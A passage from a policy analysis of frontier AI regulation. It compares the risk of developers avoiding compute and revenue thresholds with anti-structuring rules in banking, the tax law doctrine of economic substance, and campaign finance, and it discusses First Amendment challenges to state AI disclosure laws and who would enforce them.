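4. A final order needs written findings. It lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes new findings and renews it.

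Until a final order was issued, a developer could ask a court to lift a provisional one only on constitutional grounds, so a preliminary judgement could keep a commercial model offline for a long time. Anthropic's draft bill instead requires a court hearing before the government can block a model, which protects developers better but would be slower in an emergency.

The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Developers would have a known procedure, but gaps in the emergency power would be harder to fill with other powers. A dangerous model trained from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall into one such gap because it is below the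 threshold. Other powers might still be available against it, though, since the clause protects only models above the threshold.

### Banning people from splitting deposits

Other areas of law try to stop avoidance with general rules that do not depend on a number. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer with $18,000 might deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. The bank would have to add the deposits together if he made them on the same day, much as the AI laws add together the stages of training, but he avoids that rule by spreading them over two days.

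In 1985 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of a man who had bought $100,000 worth of checks in amounts below $10,000, because no law prohibited this. In response, Congress made it a crime the next year to split transactions to avoid a reporting requirement, which lawyers call structuring. The ban applies even if the money comes from a legal source.

The statute originally punished only people who violated it "willfully." Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying checks for just under $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction, five to four, because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year, but prosecutors still have to show that a customer knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

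Nobody has a good measure of how much splitting the ban prevents, because successful splitting leaves no report. Banks filed 20.8 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year, so the system still produces plenty of information. The ban's harm to innocent people is better documented. In 2013 the IRS seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and made small deposits because her mother had told her it saved the bank paperwork. The IRS returned the money the following year. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined 278 structuring cases in which it could tell where the money came from, and found that the source was legal in 252 of them, or 91 percent. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

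An AI law could similarly ban developers from dividing a training project in order to stay under a threshold. The ban would cover Companies A and B if they planned their handover to avoid the law, even if the counting rules did not. Purpose would in one respect be easier to prove than it is with bank customers, because a large training project leaves budgets, contracts and emails, and there are few enough developers that investigators could read them. But companies also share work for ordinary reasons. A small laboratory that bought a half-trained model because it could not afford to train one from scratch would have to worry that an investigator might read its emails as evidence of avoidance. The ban would also not cover a developer that stayed under the threshold by training less.

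### Economic substance

Tax law has a broader rule. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to get some shares out of her company without paying the tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, closed it six days after founding it and received the shares. Every step matched the wording of a tax exemption for corporate reorganizations. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court still refused her the exemption, because the second company had no purpose except to avoid tax.

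Courts developed this into the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it other than that tax. A taxpayer who fails either test loses the tax benefit and, even if he acted in good faith, pays a penalty of 20 percent of the underpaid tax, or 40 percent if he did not disclose the relevant facts.

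Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation predicted that the 2010 provision would raise $4.5 billion over ten years, but its actual effect is hard to separate from that of the doctrine courts were already applying. The loss of certainty is easier to see. Under the statute, earlier case law still determines when the doctrine is relevant. The IRS announced in 2010 that it would not publish a list of safe transactions or rule in advance on whether the doctrine applied to a particular plan. For about a decade, it required examiners to get senior approval before imposing the penalty, which restrained the penalty's use but made the rule weaker in practice than as written.

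Applied to AI, the doctrine would work best against arrangements that exist only on paper. If a developer passed the last stage of training to a sister company with no other business, a regulator could treat the two companies as one and count all their compute together. It could also disregard a subsidiary that a company created only to keep its revenue under $500 million.

It would work poorly where the avoidance changes the product itself. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations does give a model less training, just as the A800 did have slower links than the A100. A court could call such a change trivial, but it would then have to decide how much worse a product must be before the difference counts, a technical question the numerical line was meant to settle.

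When the IRS wins an economic substance case years after the transaction, it can still collect the unpaid tax with interest. A regulator that won a similar case against an AI developer could collect a penalty, but the developer would already have released the model without the assessments the law required.

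## How far does the comparison with campaign finance hold?

The campaign finance record is a good guide to how people behave near a clear legal threshold, but a much poorer guide to what lawmakers are allowed to do about that behavior. US courts kept campaign rules narrow to protect political speech, a concern that mostly doesn't apply to a compute threshold. It may apply to the reports that developers must publish once they cross one, and a case now before federal judges could clarify to what extent it does.

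### What it costs to stay below the line

Citizens for Reform gave up nothing by leaving "vote against" out of the Yellowtail ad. A developer that trains with less compute usually gets a weaker model, so AI thresholds should be harder to game. How much harder depends on how much compute the developer has to cut. Suppose again that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. The developer then loses the time it would have to wait for better algorithms to make up for the cut.

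| Cut in training compute | Time lost |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | About four weeks |
| 50 percent | One year |
| 90 percent | About three years and four months |

A leading laboratory planning a training run of 10^27 operations would be unlikely to accept falling three years behind just to avoid publishing a safety framework. But a company whose planned run is just over the threshold would lose little more by staying under it than Yellowtail's opponents lost by avoiding the campaign finance trigger. Distillation can reduce the loss for both developers.

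### A few firms, out of public view

Thousands of groups buy political ads, while roughly five laboratories work at the frontier. A regulator could get to know each laboratory and read its plans, which makes a standard more practical than it was for the FEC. A vague rule would also silence fewer people. Free Speech, with three members and $10,000 to spend, could not easily pay a lawyer to interpret part (b), but a company that spends $140 million on a training run can. But each laboratory that avoids an AI law matters more, because it could be a fifth of the frontier, whereas a group that avoided the magic words test added only a few ads to a very large number.

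Campaign ads are easier for regulators to observe than AI training. Sponsors could hide their donors but not their ads, so rivals could complain and researchers could buy storyboards of the ads and count them. Outsiders cannot watch a training run, so an AI regulator depends much more on company records and on employees who speak up.

Employees who report avoidance may have little protection. Bullock notes that the June 2026 federal draft would protect only those who report a violation of federal law. A developer that deliberately stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations has not broken the law, so an employee who reported this to the government would have no protection under that clause.

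### Ads stayed the same and models did not

The magic words test was about as poor in 1976 as in 2000, and an attack ad from 2000 would still work today. A compute threshold, however, can be well placed when a legislature adopts it and badly placed soon afterwards, even if nobody games it. More ordinary models exceed the threshold as budgets grow, and better algorithms allow capable models to stay below it.

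The nearest equivalent in campaign finance to technical progress in AI is the move of advertising to the internet, which took about two decades to open a large gap in the 2002 Act. A regulator relying on the campaign finance record would therefore underestimate how quickly an AI threshold can go wrong, and might also blame avoidance for what is only technical progress.

### Can a state make developers publish?

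Congress wrote broad campaign finance rules and the Supreme Court narrowed them, whereas California chose its 10^26 threshold freely. If the legislature replaced that number with a vaguer test, a developer challenging it would have a weaker case than the advertisers had, because the test would determine who must follow safety rules, not who may criticize a candidate.

But many of the state laws' requirements make companies publish information, and so regulate their speech. Courts judge such requirements by one of three tests, which *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out.

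| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what somebody must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' ads | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about goods or services | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

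Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review, so the choice of test often decides the case.

The main AI case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as where the data came from and whether any of it was synthetic. The law has no size threshold. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled it to speak, was too vague and took its trade secrets.

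On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reprints much of his order in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He used intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has seldom applied *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, but that it had a "distinct possibility" of winning once the court had more evidence, for instance about whether the summaries are useful to consumers.

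Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for now. He conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity" by itself, but found that the 12 topics explained it and that the list did not have to be complete. The *Buckley* Court was much stricter about a law that carried criminal penalties for political speech. If other judges follow Bernal, drafters of AI laws can use some loose terms as long as they add examples. Due process may be a bigger obstacle to orders against a single model, such as the one against Anthropic's Fable 5.

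xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where it argued that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing for a relaxed test when a law makes companies give accurate information about their products. At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and developers still have to post the summaries.

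Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but a broad ruling for xAI could threaten both, along with the Illinois law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expected the courts to lean towards the state, but worried that such suits can suspend a law while models keep improving. Colorado's AI law faces challenges from xAI and the US Justice Department, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

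### Facts, forecasts and the climate ruling

Developers may learn more about SB 53 from a Ninth Circuit ruling on climate change than from the training data case. On November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided panel considered two California laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires companies with more than $500 million to report how climate change threatens their finances.

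The panel let California require companies to report their own emissions, including those from the energy they buy. These were facts about a company's operations, and reporting them did not require anyone to "attribute culpability" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026) or endorse the state's policies. The panel applied intermediate scrutiny to this duty. It applied strict scrutiny to the rest, and found that California probably could not require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or their own financial risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports called for predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

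The ruling is preliminary, and no court has applied it to frontier AI. If one did, the outcome would probably vary by duty within the state AI laws.

| Duty in the state AI laws | Closest duty in the climate case | Likely position in court |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a released model | A company's own emissions | Strong |
| Reports of safety incidents | A company's own emissions | Strong |
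| Description of existing safety practices | A company's own emissions | Fairly strong |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Financial risk from climate change | Uncertain |

California could defend the risk summaries by arguing that a developer is describing its own product and using thresholds it chose. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's mandatory warning about cell phone radiation, even though people disagreed about the danger. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts later struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk, and experts also dispute catastrophic risk from AI.

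In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny when it blocked a law's requirement that businesses report on how their online products might expose children to harmful content. In a passage quoted by AEI, a think tank, the court objected that the law "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". That objection applies less well to a report on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But the reports on children required businesses to judge risk, as the AI summaries do.

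This reverses the usual position in campaign finance, where the Supreme Court struck down spending limits and accepted disclosure as the milder alternative. Campaign disclosure laws mainly require facts, such as who paid and how much. In the climate case, the judges suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies write about them. By the same reasoning, a state might be able to make a developer test its model or protect the weights from theft, even if it could not make the developer publish its opinion of a risk. State legislators chose transparency as the lightest kind of AI regulation, but it may be the kind most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment would also limit the federal bills, but it does not limit the EU.

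One legally weak duty can also endanger the others in the same law. WilmerHale warns that if the trial court cannot separate the rule on suppliers' emissions from the rest of California's law, the state could lose all of it, including the part the judges accepted.

### Who would enforce the rules

The FEC's four-vote rule keeps either party from using election law against the other. The AI laws don't regulate candidates, and officials can enforce these laws without the other party's agreement.

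| Enforcer | What it takes to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FEC | Four votes, normally including both parties | Deadlock |
| State attorneys general | One official's decision to sue | Limited technical staff |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | A Commission decision, which a developer can challenge in court | Little record of using its powers |
| Under Secretary of Commerce, under the FRONTIER Act | One federal official's decision | Dependence on the president's priorities |

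The AI enforcers are therefore less likely to be paralyzed, but enforcement depends more on who holds the office. An official who can act alone can also ignore a friendly company or pursue one the administration dislikes.

Bullock thinks the Commerce Department is far better equipped than any state to write detailed technical rules. New York lets its Department of Financial Services make some rules under the RAISE Act, but he doubts that a state financial agency can supervise California software companies as closely. He is less confident that Commerce would use its capacity, because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, still seemed skeptical about AI safety in July 2026. He also warns that courts have grown suspicious of agencies that read broad powers into a statute, so a federal regulator might have trouble filling gaps Congress leaves.

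Maximum penalties differ even more than staffing. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Private groups may try to act where officials have not. On November 12, 2026, online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop them from developing new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups are asking for much more than any of the state laws requires, so the suit is weak evidence of how those laws would work in practice.

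### What mistakes cost

A trigger that misses a dangerous AI model could allow far more harm than one that misses a campaign ad. The harm from a missed ad is usually small, because opponents can answer it and one ad among hundreds of thousands of airings seldom decides an election. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies.

The effects of restricting too much also differ. Wisconsin Right to Life won its case nearly three years after the election in which it had wanted to run its ads. A developer can usually release a delayed model later, though it may lose customers and the delay may hold up useful research, including safety research.

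These differences favor covering more AI models than necessary, but only if the duties are cheap. A reporting duty that costs a developer $2 million pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points. If the duty instead delays a release at a cost of $500 million, it has to reduce the chance by 50 percentage points. A larger possible disaster would justify more expensive duties, but nobody can estimate these probabilities well. The severity of AI risk is therefore a better argument for broad reporting duties than for broad licensing.

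### Would tax or banking law be a better guide?

There is a good case for setting campaign finance aside. Tax and banking rules govern money and conduct, so courts have let the government supplement numerical thresholds with tests of purpose and substance. A taxpayer generally has to prove that he qualifies for a deduction, whereas Chief Justice Roberts told courts to resolve doubts about an ad in the speaker's favor. Frontier developers also resemble large banks more than advocacy groups. They are few and rich, and they keep detailed records that examiners could inspect before anything went wrong. On this view, the history of campaign finance law mostly shows what happens when a hostile court and a deadlocked commission are in charge of a law, and AI regulation need not have either.

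The courts and the FEC explain why the gaps stayed open for so long, but not why people looked for them. People respond to a visible line in much the same way in campaign finance, export controls and labor law. Nvidia redesigned its chips around export limits that had nothing to do with speech and that officials could change without waiting for Congress. French manufacturers stopped at 49 employees to stay below a threshold in ordinary labor law.

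Banking is also less reassuring than people who raise this objection assume. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which stricter rules automatically applied to a bank from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its examiners had identified problems at the bank but had not done enough to make managers fix them.

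The state AI laws also lack most of what makes banking supervision work. Their enforcers have no resident examiners and no license to revoke. The laws are much closer to campaign finance because they rely on a threshold, company reports and an official who learns mainly from what companies choose to write. Banking would become the better comparison if Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed outsiders would continuously assess the largest developers.
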